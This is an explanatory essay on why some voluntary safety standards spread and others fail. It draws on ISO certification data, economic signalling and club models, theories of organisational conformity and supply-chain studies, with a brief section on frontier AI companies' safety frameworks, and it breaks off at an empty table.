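# Why some voluntary safety standards get adopted and others are ignored

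## What a voluntary safety standard is and what counts as adopting one

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements or practices that no law obliges an organisation to follow. Some spread across most of their field. More than one million organisations trust ISO 9001, a standard for managing the quality of an organisation's work, according to its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Others fail to spread. Do Not Track, a browser signal used to ask websites not to follow a person from site to site, never reached "sufficient deployment", and its working group stopped work on it, according to *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019).

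Many safety and ethical standards are voluntary, and the people who write them usually cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Adoption therefore depends on factors such as how much the standard costs to follow, who asks for it and whether anyone can check compliance. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now handle some of the gravest risks of their products through policies they wrote themselves, so it matters in practice which of these factors have led people to adopt earlier standards and keep following them.

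### Kinds of standard and who writes them

The *TBT Agreement*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade, defines a document of product rules as a "technical regulation" if compliance is mandatory and a "standard" if it is voluntary. A recognised body must also have approved the standard, so rules a company writes for itself do not count. Lawyers also use a broader term, soft law, which Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines as a programme that creates substantial expectations that a government cannot directly enforce.

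Compatibility standards specify how separate products work together, such as the shape of a plug or the format in which a browser and a website exchange data. A maker who ignores one has an immediate problem, because its product won't connect to others. Performance standards set a result that a product must reach in a test, such as how much of a blow a helmet must absorb, and leave the design to the maker.

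Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, what staff write down, and how the organisation finds and corrects its mistakes. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. These standards do not specify the results an organisation must achieve, so a factory with an ISO 14001 certificate can pollute more than a factory without one.

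An ethical code sets duties for the members of a profession. A well-known example is the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on human subjects. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the developer of the Claude models handles catastrophic risks, reached version 3.4 less than three years after version 1.0.

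Most formal standards come from committees. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are private bodies in which national delegations have equal votes, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), both act on proposals from their members, typically revise a standard every five years, and charge for most of their texts because sales help fund the organizations. Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Professional associations and industry consortia also write standards. Do Not Track, for example, came from the World Wide Web Consortium.

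Voluntary AI standards have an even wider range of authors. Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, of which the public sector alone had created 36%. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the same project, classifies 344 of them as recommendations or strategies, 158 as statements of principle, only 60 as standards, and 16 as certification or voluntary programmes. Brookings reported that about 30% of the 634 publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Most of what people loosely call AI standards from those years therefore gave outsiders very little to check.

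### Certification and auditing

Certification is a written finding by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard. The body that wrote the standard usually does not certify organisations against it. ISO does not certify anyone, as it notes in its survey of certificates (ISO, 2017). Separate certification bodies do, and accreditation bodies check them. According to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), ISO's yearly count covers certificates from certifiers accredited by members of an international association of accreditation bodies.

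For a management-system standard, the audit usually has two stages. The auditor first checks the organisation's documents for the required procedures, then visits to interview staff, sample records and watch some of the work. If practice departs from the standard, the auditor records a nonconformity, which the organisation has to correct. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits in between. The organisation under audit chooses the certifier and pays the fee. Compliance with a performance standard is easier to check, since any competent laboratory can repeat the helmet test. An auditor of processes sees only a sample of the work, on days that the organisation usually knows about in advance.

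Much research relies on certificates because they are easy to count, but the totals can mislead. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2024, against 837,978 the year before. A rise of three quarters in one year is unlikely to reflect a change in what companies do. ISO warned in its 2017 summary that totals fluctuate with the number of certifiers who take part in the survey. One certificate can also cover several sites, so the number of certificates differs from the number of certified workplaces.

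### Four levels of adoption

Uptake is the share of eligible organisations that adopt a standard. The figure means little without knowing what counted as adopting. Adopting can mean at least four things: announcing that the organisation follows the standard, obtaining a certificate, doing what the standard requires day to day, or achieving the safety result the standard was meant to produce.

In a hypothetical case, a trade association with 100 member plants publishes a standard for work inside storage tanks. A colleague must test the air with a meter before anyone climbs in, and then stand by the hatch.

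| Level | What it means here | Plants out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing | The plant's website carries a pledge to follow the standard | 90 |
| Certifying | An outside auditor has issued a certificate | 45 |
| Practising | Staff test the air before every entry | 20 |
| Achieving the safety result | Gas overcomes fewer workers than before | 12 |

The pledge is free, and 90 of the 100 plants make it. Half of those 90 pay for an audit and pass, because their forms are in order and the crew tests the air properly while the auditor is watching. At 25 of these 45 plants, the night shift skips the test. The other 20 test the air every time, but at eight of them the meter detects low oxygen and not the poisonous gas that collects in their tanks. The association can truthfully report 90% uptake by counting pledges, but a safety inspector who turned up unannounced would put it at 20%.

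Management scholars call such gaps decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished a gap between policy and practice, as on the night shift, from a gap between means and ends, as with the useless meter. They argued that the means–ends gap has become more common and consequential as outside pressure pushes organisations to carry out their policies in earnest. The policy–practice gap persists, though. A company adopts a standard symbolically when it announces the standard or gets certified without changing daily practice to match. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, cites earlier research that found companies often did this with the environmental standard.

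A plant can reach one level of adoption without reaching the earlier ones. For example, it may have tested the air for decades without ever hearing of the association's pledge. The safety result is the hardest level to observe because accidents are rare, and even a plant that skipped every test last year may have hurt nobody. Most studies therefore measure announcing or certifying, and their findings may not hold for practice.

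### Features that might predict uptake

Seven features come up again and again as explanations for why a standard spreads.

Cost is everything the adopter gives up, including fees, staff time, slower work and lost revenue. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) reviewed case studies of internet protocols for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. They counted retraining, new hardware and disruption to a firm's business model as costs, and concluded that a protocol does best when each organisation that has to change gains more than it gives up. They also found that good technical design made little difference to early success.

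Adoption by peers is the share of similar organisations that already follow the standard. Thaler and Aboba distinguished protocols that benefit the first user from those that leave users worse off until enough others join. An early adopter of the second kind risks staying worse off if too few others follow. A safety standard that slows a company down can work the same way if its competitors don't slow down too.

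Verifiability is how reliably and easily an outsider can tell whether an organisation meets a requirement. For example, anyone with a browser can see whether a website encrypts its connection. But outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory would stop a project after a bad test result until it gets one, and they may not find out even then.

The other four features concern the power others have over the adopter. A procurement hook is a buyer's rule that it will buy only from suppliers that meet a standard, or will prefer them. The three big American carmakers set their suppliers a deadline for ISO 14001 certification. *Get the most from ISO 14001*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, suggests that the standard might not have won acceptance otherwise, but it offers no comparison to support this. A gatekeeper is a party, such as a journal, funder, insurer or browser maker, whose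 permission an organisation needs and who can make meeting the standard a condition of giving it.

A liability link exists when following a standard changes what an organisation may have to pay in court or for insurance. Judges may treat the standard as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. A legislature can go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects an organisation from some liability if it followed a named standard. Regulatory threat is the prospect of a binding law if voluntary adoption falls short. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who set up an age-rating system to avoid government regulation.

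These features overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. An insurer that refuses to cover uncertified firms is both a gatekeeper and a liability link. A bill in parliament may frighten companies directly and may also lead their customers to ask for certificates.

### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most start from capability thresholds, which describe an ability that would make severe harm possible. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help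 in creating a known threat. The company then tests its models, typically before release and also during training. Under the more careful policies, it tries to draw out everything the model can do, so that a low score does not just reflect weak testing. When a model nears a threshold, the company adds safeguards: tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and limits on what users can get the model to do. It also promises to hold back if those safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, the company's reason was that some commitments only make sense if other developers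 match them. Even without that commitment, Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model in November 2026, until at least January, over safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

### Traps in the evidence

Failed standards leave few records. Do Not Track is unusual in having an official notice of its end, and that notice gives the reason in only one sentence. Many committees probably stop meeting without announcing it. A researcher who starts from a catalogue of current standards or a register of certificates therefore sees mostly standards that survived, and may credit their success to features that the failed ones shared. Surveys can also miss failures. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that 861 respondents confirmed quality and safety as the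 main drivers of adoption, but the survey covered standards users, not people who had considered a standard and decided against it.

Adoption is also hard to judge early. Thaler and Aboba thought nobody could call an average protocol a failure until five to ten years had passed, because every protocol starts with no users. If the same is roughly true of company policies, even the oldest frontier AI framework, from September 2023, is still too recent to judge.

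Adopters also differ from non-adopters before they adopt. In the invented trade association, the audit costs little for a plant that already tests the air, so such plants sign up early. Comparing accident rates afterwards would make the standard look more effective than it is, because those plants were safer to begin with. If plants with bad reputations join to repair them, the comparison can instead make the standard look less effective than it is. The best remedy is a natural experiment, though good ones are scarce. In a natural experiment, a change outside the researcher's control alters one condition for some organisations and not for others, as when one journal starts to require a practice and its rivals do not.

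Many voluntary standards later became law. Policymakers can make a standard binding by referring to it in regulation, and companies that adopt it after that are obeying more than choosing. This has already begun with frontier AI frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. A count of published frameworks today therefore includes both companies that chose to write one and companies that had to, and some of the early adopters may have acted because they expected the law.

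## What economic and organisational theory predicts about adoption

The features that might explain uptake all fit into one comparison of gains and losses. A firm that cares only about money adopts a standard if

*vM* + *B* + *L* + *T* ≥ *C* + *D*

where *v* is a share between 0 and 1 and the rest are sums of money:

- *M* is what the firm's reputation would gain if every outsider could tell adopters from non-adopters, and *v* is the share of outsiders who can.
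- *B* is the profit from buyers who require the standard.
- *L* is the liability the firm saves, in court or on its insurance.
- *T* is the value to the firm of averting regulation.
- *C* is the cost of complying.
- *D* is the cost of delay, meaning the business a firm loses by moving more slowly than its rivals.

A gatekeeper's demand has the same effect as *B*, because a firm that loses its insurer also loses any business that required the insurance. Adoption by peers matters mainly through its effect on *D*, which shrinks if rivals slow down too.

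Suppose a firm would gain *M* = $5 million if every outsider could tell that it had adopted a standard, adoption costs *C* = $4 million, and there are no other costs or benefits. The firm adopts if every outsider can tell, but not if only half can, because it then gains only $2.5 million. It breaks even when the share who can tell, *v*, is 0.8. If a large customer starts to require the standard, adding a benefit *B* of $2 million, the gain at *v* = 0.5 rises to $4.5 million and the firm adopts, although outsiders can check no more than before. But if following the standard would also delay a product and lose $10 million in sales, the total cost rises to $14 million. The firm then wouldn't adopt even at *v* = 1, because it would gain only $7 million.

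The customer's rule was worth 2 in each of these situations but changed the firm's decision in only one. At *v* = 1 the firm would have adopted without the rule, and with a delay cost of 10 it would have refused even with it. So a study may find no effect of buyers' requirements simply because the firms it covered were far from the point at which such a requirement would change their decision.

Real compliance costs are often far below $4 million. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) puts the initial cost of an ISO 14001 system and its audit at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, so a single contract could determine whether adoption is worthwhile. *L* can also be negative. *In Search of ISO* (Delmas, 2003) points out that a firm preparing for certification may discover that it has been breaking the law, and that regulators could use the discovery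 against it.

### Standards as signals

A firm gains reputation from adopting a standard only if outsiders learn something new about the firm from its adoption. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an action can be informative in this way, using job applicants as the example. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't affect productivity, but each unit of it costs a weaker applicant 1 and a stronger applicant only a half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant gets no education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and a stronger one gets *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly. If *y\** is below 1,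 everyone gets that much education and the employer learns nothing from it, and if *y\** is above 2, nobody does.

A signal is informative only if it costs good performers less than poor ones. A plant that already tests the air in its tanks can get certified cheaply, so customers might learn something about the plant from a certificate. They learn nothing from a pledge on a website, because any plant can post one for almost nothing.

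A standard can sort firms accurately without making anyone better off. If half of Spence's applicants are of each type and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With *y\** set at 1.5, the weaker applicants get 1 and the stronger ones get 1.25 (2 minus 0.75 in study costs), so both groups are worse off. Similarly, a safety certificate could spread widely and correctly identify the safer firms without changing how any firm works.

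*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would value the same car at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price drives out the better cars, and the average car left is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars sell at any price, even though buyers would value every one of them more than its owner does.

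Akerlof used the insurers' term, adverse selection, for the version of this problem in which the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy cover. A voluntary standard without checks can attract the wrong firms in a similar way, because firms with bad records gain most from its reputation and give up little if they don't intend to comply. Once outsiders notice who has joined, they trust the badge less. If the benefit of membership, *M*, drops from 5 to 3 as a result, a firm that spends 4 on complying will leave, while a firm that paid only for the logo will stay.

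### When a false claim pays

Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, split the firm's choice into two steps: whether to join, and then whether to keep the rules or shirk. A similar sum covers the second step. Suppose outsiders believe any firm that claims to follow the standard until somebody exposes it. Honest adoption earns 5 and costs 4, which leaves 1. A false claim costs 0.5, for some paperwork and a logo. It also earns 5, unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *p*. In that case the firm earns nothing and loses a further 3. The expected return on lying is

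5(1 − *p*) − 3*p* − 0.5 = 4.5 − 8*p*

Honesty does better than lying only if 1 is greater than 4.5 − 8*p*, so the audit's chance of catching a cheat, *p*, must exceed 0.4375, or about 44%. If the audit catches only one cheat in five (*p* = 0.2), lying is worth 2.9, almost three times as much as honesty.

A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. If exposure costs 12 instead of 3, it falls to about 21%. A stricter standard can raise it. If compliance costs 6 instead of 4, and the stricter standard impresses outsiders enough to raise *M* to 7, honest adoption still leaves 1, but *p* now has to exceed 55% because cheating saves more. A committee that tightens its rules without paying for more inspection may therefore lead honest members to cheat.

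Some firms would lose money by complying, so they must choose between lying and staying out, which earns them nothing. With the original numbers, they lie whenever the chance of exposure, *p*, is below about 56%. At 50%, firms with low costs comply, while those with high costs pretend to.

*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compared the rules of more than 400 programmes worldwide and found that some programmes had much more effective rules than others. Weak monitoring let members shirk even where the standard was strong. Outsiders also had trouble telling which programmes had effective rules, so a standard with strong monitoring may get little credit for it.

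### Standards as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, explains why a firm might join a programme rather than follow good practices on its own and advertise the fact. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise that a firm can quietly drop, and a programme's rules are usually harder to change than one firm's policy. The review treats such a programme as a club. Members' main burden is complying with the rules, and in return they may use the club's name. Non-members can't use the name, and one member's use of it doesn't leave less for the others.

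According to club theory, adoption depends mainly on how much a club's rules demand of members and what happens to members who ignore them. Potoski and Prakash use the term "swords" for the club's means of enforcement, which are outside audits, published information and sanctions. All of these cost money, which limits how many a club can use. Demanding rules make the club's name more valuable but deter firms that would spend more on complying than they would gain from membership. A bigger club is better known, up to a point, but if every firm belongs, the name no longer identifies the leaders.

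A firm may also decline to adopt a standard because it doesn't trust the body that runs it. After the firm has spent money on joining, that body could tighten the rules, or weaken them and damage the reputation the firm paid to share. Potoski and Prakash suggest that voting rules can reassure both members and outsiders. A change to an ISO standard, for example, needs the approval of two-thirds of the members who took part in developing it and three-quarters of all voting members.

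*Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models a market where customers can't observe how a firm produces and don't believe uncertified claims. Without a club, no firm in the model spends anything on greener production, because it couldn't charge more for the result. The cost per member of running a club falls as the club grows, then rises. The best size depends on who runs it. An industry association looks after its members and may want to keep newcomers out, while an environmental group cares about the total benefit to the public. A government usually has to let in every firm that qualifies. Oddly, if customers can work out that a club has grown too big for its standard to be credible, a government may choose imperfect monitoring to limit the club's size.

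Outsiders also have to reward the adopters they recognise. If they don't, *M* is close to zero and verification doesn't help. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment in which women were more likely to buy clothes after reading that the maker belonged to a programme against water pollution. The same information had no effect on men, or on customers at outlet stores.

### Averting a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled consumers who must bear a cost to bring in regulation. Firms can keep them out of politics by restraining themselves first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 8 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 3. Without self-regulation, they would campaign. But if the industry voluntarily gave them something worth 6, the law would add only 2, which is less than the campaign would cost. Anything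 above 5 would be enough to prevent the campaign, so the industry has no reason to go as far as the law would.

If firms adopt voluntary standards to head off regulation, adoption should rise with the threat of regulation, and the standards should be weaker than the law they want to avoid. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew. But they measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and a growing membership might also mean that more customers care about pollution.

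If the law never comes, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing. Each firm's *T* therefore reflects only the effect of its own adoption. Suppose the law would cost a firm 10. In an industry of a hundred firms, one firm's adoption might lower the chance of a law by one percentage point, so *T* is 0.1. In an industry of five, it might lower the chance by 30 points, so *T* is 3. Standards of this kind should therefore do best in industries with few firms, or where a trade association can make every firm take part. The American Chemistry Council, for instance, requires its members to take part in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme.

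*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. A single company that stays out can therefore make stricter regulation more likely for the rest, which gives them a reason to press it to join.

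Potoski and Prakash find it plausible that some programmes were set up to prevent legislation, but they point out that this can't explain why environmental groups, which are often hostile to the firms concerned, have set up their own programmes in forestry and fishing. Firms may also adopt a standard because they expect a law and want to be ready for it. Delmas gives the example of a 1993 European environmental management scheme, which the European Commission had wanted to make compulsory. The Commission gave way to business lobbying but kept the right to try again, and some firms took up ISO 14001 as preparation. The content of the standard should show which motive firms have. Those preparing for a law will pick a standard that resembles it, whereas those hoping to prevent one will pick the least demanding standard that keeps campaigners quiet.

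### Waiting for rivals

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available. They found that it can't if all firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too. The last firm to choose will switch if the others have, the firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first, which can switch safely. But if firms are unsure what the others want, each may wait for another to go first, and the industry can keep the old standard even though every firm would prefer to switch. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

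A small doubt about whether its rivals will adopt can stop a firm from adopting. The firm from the first example, with *v* = 0.5 and *B* = 2, gains 4.5 from adopting and pays 4 to comply. Suppose delay costs it 10 if its rivals don't adopt and nothing if they do. If it thinks they will adopt with probability *r*, its expected delay cost is 10(1 − *r*). Adopting is worthwhile only if that cost is no more than 0.5, so the firm must be at least 95% sure that its rivals will adopt. In an industry of such firms, every firm could be willing to adopt if the others did, and still none might adopt.

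When each firm wants to do what the others do, talking to each other might be enough to get them all to adopt a standard. A safety standard that slows its adopters down can create a worse problem, because a firm may have more to gain from going fast once all its rivals have agreed to go slowly. If a firm would still lose by adopting after everyone else had, its rivals' promises won't be enough, and adoption depends on someone who can make refusal expensive, such as a buyer, an insurer or a legislature. If firms adopt once their rivals have visibly committed themselves, that would show that the industry has the first problem and its firms only needed reassurance.

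### Conformity and ease of use

The theories so far assume that firms work out what adoption is worth to them. Many sociologists of organisations doubt that firms can, particularly when a standard is new and nobody knows what it achieves. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, above all the state. Imitative (or "mimetic") pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that doesn't know what works copies one that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with the same training move between employers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

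DiMaggio and Powell had seen these pressures at WNET, New York's public television station, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding that WNET relied on, and the station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

None of the three pressures requires evidence that the practice works. They also make symbolic adoption look normal. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* surveys this research and presents the decoupling of policy from practice as a companion claim. Economists expect false claims where exposure is unlikely, while sociologists expect a gap between policy and practice wherever outsiders insist on something that doesn't suit the work. The managers involved may not think of this gap as lying.

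The economic and sociological accounts differ partly in vocabulary. When a carmaker demands a certificate from its suppliers, an economist counts the demand under *B* and a sociologist calls it coercive pressure. Delmas combined the approaches by assuming that firms compare costs and benefits as they perceive them, and that powerful organisations influence those perceptions. The two accounts still lead to different predictions about what happens when a buyer drops its requirement. Firms that adopted the standard for the buyer's sake should let their certificates lapse if they were weighing costs and benefits, but keep renewing if they have come to take the standard for granted.

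*Standards adoption* (Van de Kaa, 2023) reviewed 22 empirical studies and found that coercive pressure was a statistically significant predictor of adoption in nine, more than any other factor, though researchers had also considered it most often.

According to Everett Rogers's theory of how new ideas spread, as summarised in TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, people adopt an innovation faster if they see it as better than what it replaces, compatible with their values and needs, simple, easy to try on a small scale, and visible in its results. A standard that a company can test at one plant should therefore spread faster than one that has to apply everywhere at once. Safety standards are at a disadvantage because accidents are rare with or without them, so their results are hard to see.

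### Where the theories disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over strict standards. A stricter standard raises *C*, which deters members, but may also raise *M*, which attracts them. Potoski and Prakash expect demanding programmes to have fewer members, other things being equal. In *Government Clubs*, a study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Coglianese and Nash found that those offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. They attributed this to how the agency had designed the programmes. The pattern would fit if the agency required more of firms before granting them greater relief.

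Signalling theory allows that tightening a standard could also increase adoption. If anyone can meet a standard, meeting it soon brings no benefit, so a stricter version could attract good performers who had seen no point in joining. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, avoids choosing between a lenient and a strict standard by offering four tiers, from Certified to Platinum.

The theories predict different results when a scheme tightens its rules and everything else stays the same. Such a change would be a better test than comparing strict schemes with lax ones, which can't settle the question because the schemes differ in many other ways.

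| What drives adoption | Who joins or leaves after the rules tighten | What happens to practice |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Members with the highest costs leave and nobody joins | The remaining members mostly comply |
| Signalling | Poor performers leave, and good performers who had stayed out join | Members comply, because outsiders can tell |
| Averting regulation | Members stay for as long as the threat lasts | Members do enough to satisfy campaigners |
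| Pressure to conform | Hardly anyone leaves | The gap between paperwork and practice widens |

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which firms joined, how safe they were beforehand and what they did afterwards. The earlier safety records would also help show whether a standard attracts the safest firms or the least safe. Signalling theory predicts that the safest firms will join when compliance is hard to fake, while adverse selection theory predicts that the least safe will join when it is easy to fake. Both could be right about different schemes, in which case new members should have better earlier records in schemes with serious audits than in schemes without them.

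The theories also differ on what happens as membership grows. Where firms are waiting for each other or copying each other, every adopter makes the next one more likely. In a club, growth eventually makes membership less informative to customers. By then, though, staying out may have become a signal too. If 95 plants out of 100 hold a certificate, customers will start to wonder why the other five don't.

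Several of these theories can explain the same rise in adoption. If a large buyer requires a standard of a hundred suppliers, one after another, the adoption curve looks much the same as if a hundred firms had imitated their neighbours. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to find firms whose peers adopted the standard for a reason that didn't apply to the firms themselves.

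## Statistical studies of which firms and countries adopt standards

Researchers rarely find firms whose peers adopted a standard for an unrelated reason, so most have compared the firms or countries that adopted a standard with those that did not. Van de Kaa reviewed 22 firm-level studies, drawn from the 121 results of a search for "standards adoption" in an index of academic papers. The studies named 158 factors, many of them the same thing under different names, which van de Kaa merged into 18. Only nine of the studies reported statistical results, on samples of between 52 and 5,110 with a median of 164. Coercive pressure was significant in all nine, and no other factor was significant in more than three.

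Studies therefore repeatedly find a link between outside pressure and adoption. The count doesn't measure the strength of that link, because a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. Van de Kaa also defined pressure very broadly. It can come from governments, customers, suppliers, competitors, business partners or shareholders, and government pressure includes making a standard compulsory, offering a tax refund or running an awareness campaign. The nine significant results for "coercive pressure" therefore can't show whether a procurement requirement works better than a regulatory threat.

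The price of the standard was not significant in any of the nine studies, but this doesn't show that cost is unimportant, because none of the nine discussed price. Only two of the 22 papers did. Price here also means just the fee that the standards body charges, not the cost of the audit, the staff time or any slowdown in the work. The expense of switching from an older standard is closer to a compliance cost, but it is also missing from the statistical results. The best hint about cost is that larger firms were more likely to adopt in three of the studies. That would make sense if much of the cost is the same for small and large firms, though large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

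Van de Kaa covered compatibility and quality standards but not safety standards as a class, although one of the nine studies classed as quality dealt with food safety. This gap is serious because much of the benefit of a safety rule can go to people who never deal with the firm. The closest substitute with a large statistical literature is ISO 14001, which also protects such people. Most of that literature compares countries, and van de Kaa excluded country comparisons too.

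### The spread of ISO 9000 between countries

The number of certificates for ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, rose from 46,571 in 1993 to 271,847 in 1998. Britain's share fell from 60% to 22%, while Thailand's count rose from 9 to 1,236 and Nigeria's from 0 to 20. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) used data on 85 countries to try to explain such differences. They tracked each country over time so that lasting differences between countries, such as legal traditions, would not distort the results.

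Their main interest was in trade. For each country, they took the number of certificates in every trading partner the year before, multiplied it by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade, and added up the results:

trade exposure = Σ (certificates in partner *j*) × (share of trade with *j*)²

A country that does half its trade with a partner holding 10,000 certificates, and the other half with a partner holding none, has an exposure of 10,000 × 0.5² = 2,500. If it spread its trade evenly over ten partners with 10,000 certificates each, its exposure would be 10 × 10,000 × 0.1² = 1,000. Squaring the shares builds in the assumption that one dominant customer has more influence than many small ones.

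Their estimates imply the following changes in a country's certificates, with everything else held constant:

| A 10% rise in this measure | Goes with this rise in certificates |
|---|---|
| Exposure to certificates through trading partners | 7.1% |
| Government consumption as a share of the economy | 4.5% |
| Foreign investment as a share of the economy | 3.6% |
| Exposure to certificates in countries that trade in similar products | 1.4% |

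The results for trading partners and foreign investment are more robust than the other two. Only they remained significant when Guler and colleagues tried a simpler statistical method. The researchers attribute the other two results' loss of significance to that method's assumptions, which fit the data badly.

Even the trade result has a weakness. Adding the trade measures to the model reduced the estimated growth due to the passage of time alone from about 59% a year to about 7%. Guler and colleagues concluded that certification had spread through trade. But a country's trade exposure is calculated partly from other countries' certificates, which were rising almost everywhere. The measure may therefore also reflect a worldwide fashion, or anything else that made certification more attractive in many countries at once.

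They also expected countries with more expertise to adopt ISO 9000 faster, and measured expertise by the number of technical articles residents published on quality and production. Expertise measured this way made no significant difference in the main model. If the professions did spread ISO 9000, this measure did not detect it.

### How a requirement travels along a supply chain

Guler and colleagues' account of the standard's history suggests why trading partners might matter so much. A requirement that begins with a few buyers in one country can reach firms elsewhere in four steps:

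1. **A public authority gives the standard its first push.** Britain had its own quality standard from 1979, with about 6,000 certificates by the time the first ones for ISO 9000 appeared in 1987. The European Community then made ISO 9000 part of its system for approving products, ahead of the single market of 1992.
2. **Certified manufacturers ask the same of their suppliers.** In a 1991 survey of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland, more than half required certified supplies.
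3. **A supplier abroad gets certified to keep the contract.** This took from nine months to more than two years, and in 1996 it cost an average of about $187,000.
4. **Other firms in the supplier's country follow.** The supplier may pass the requirement on to its own suppliers, and local competitors may want the same certificate.

The cost in the third step explains why a common standard can spread further than one buyer's private rules. Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 in profit from each contract. Certification at $187,000 isn't worthwhile if only one customer asks for it, but it is if two do, because the same certificate satisfies both. If each customer insisted on its own audit, the supplier would pay again each time. Some multinationals, including Motorola and Xerox, used their own criteria based on ISO 9000, but Guler and colleagues thought suppliers would still want the official certificate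 to sell to other customers.

Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test whether supply chains had carried the standard abroad. He identified four conditions that would all have to hold if they had. The results were consistent with the standard having spread partly from buyers to suppliers. Corbett wrote that a firm that exports goods to a country may also be importing that country's management practices. His evidence for this mechanism is more direct than national totals, because he could see which firms exported and which had certificates.

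An earlier comparison of 514 certified and 1,965 uncertified firms in the United States and Canada, which Guler and colleagues cite, also linked certification to customers' requirements. It found links with product regulation and earlier use of quality management too.

Foreign laws can also lead a supplier to adopt a voluntary standard, because its customer, or its customer's customer, has to obey them. Iguchi, Arimura and Michida (2015), in *Adoption of ISO9001 through Supply Chain in Vietnam*, surveyed Vietnamese firms about their certificates and about other countries' rules on chemicals in products. Their findings suggest that such rules may have encouraged better quality control.

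### Early and late adopters of ISO 14001

Guler and colleagues' data start six years after the first ISO 9000 certificates, so they miss the period when the standard was new and might have failed. Records for ISO 14001 go back to its launch in 1996. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2011) uses those records to compare early and late adoption in 139 countries. It splits the data at the end of 2000, by which time half of UN member states had at least one certificate. By 2006 there were 129,199 certified organisations, with 44% of certified sites in Western Europe, 41% in the Far East and 4% in the United States.

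Earlier research on American civil service reform suggested that the first adopters of a practice adopt it for its practical benefits, and later ones because others have. Delmas and Montes-Sancho expected official pressure to matter most at the start, when the standard's value was uncertain, and imitation to matter more later. The table gives their main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more certificates, and an estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

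| Factor | 1996–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
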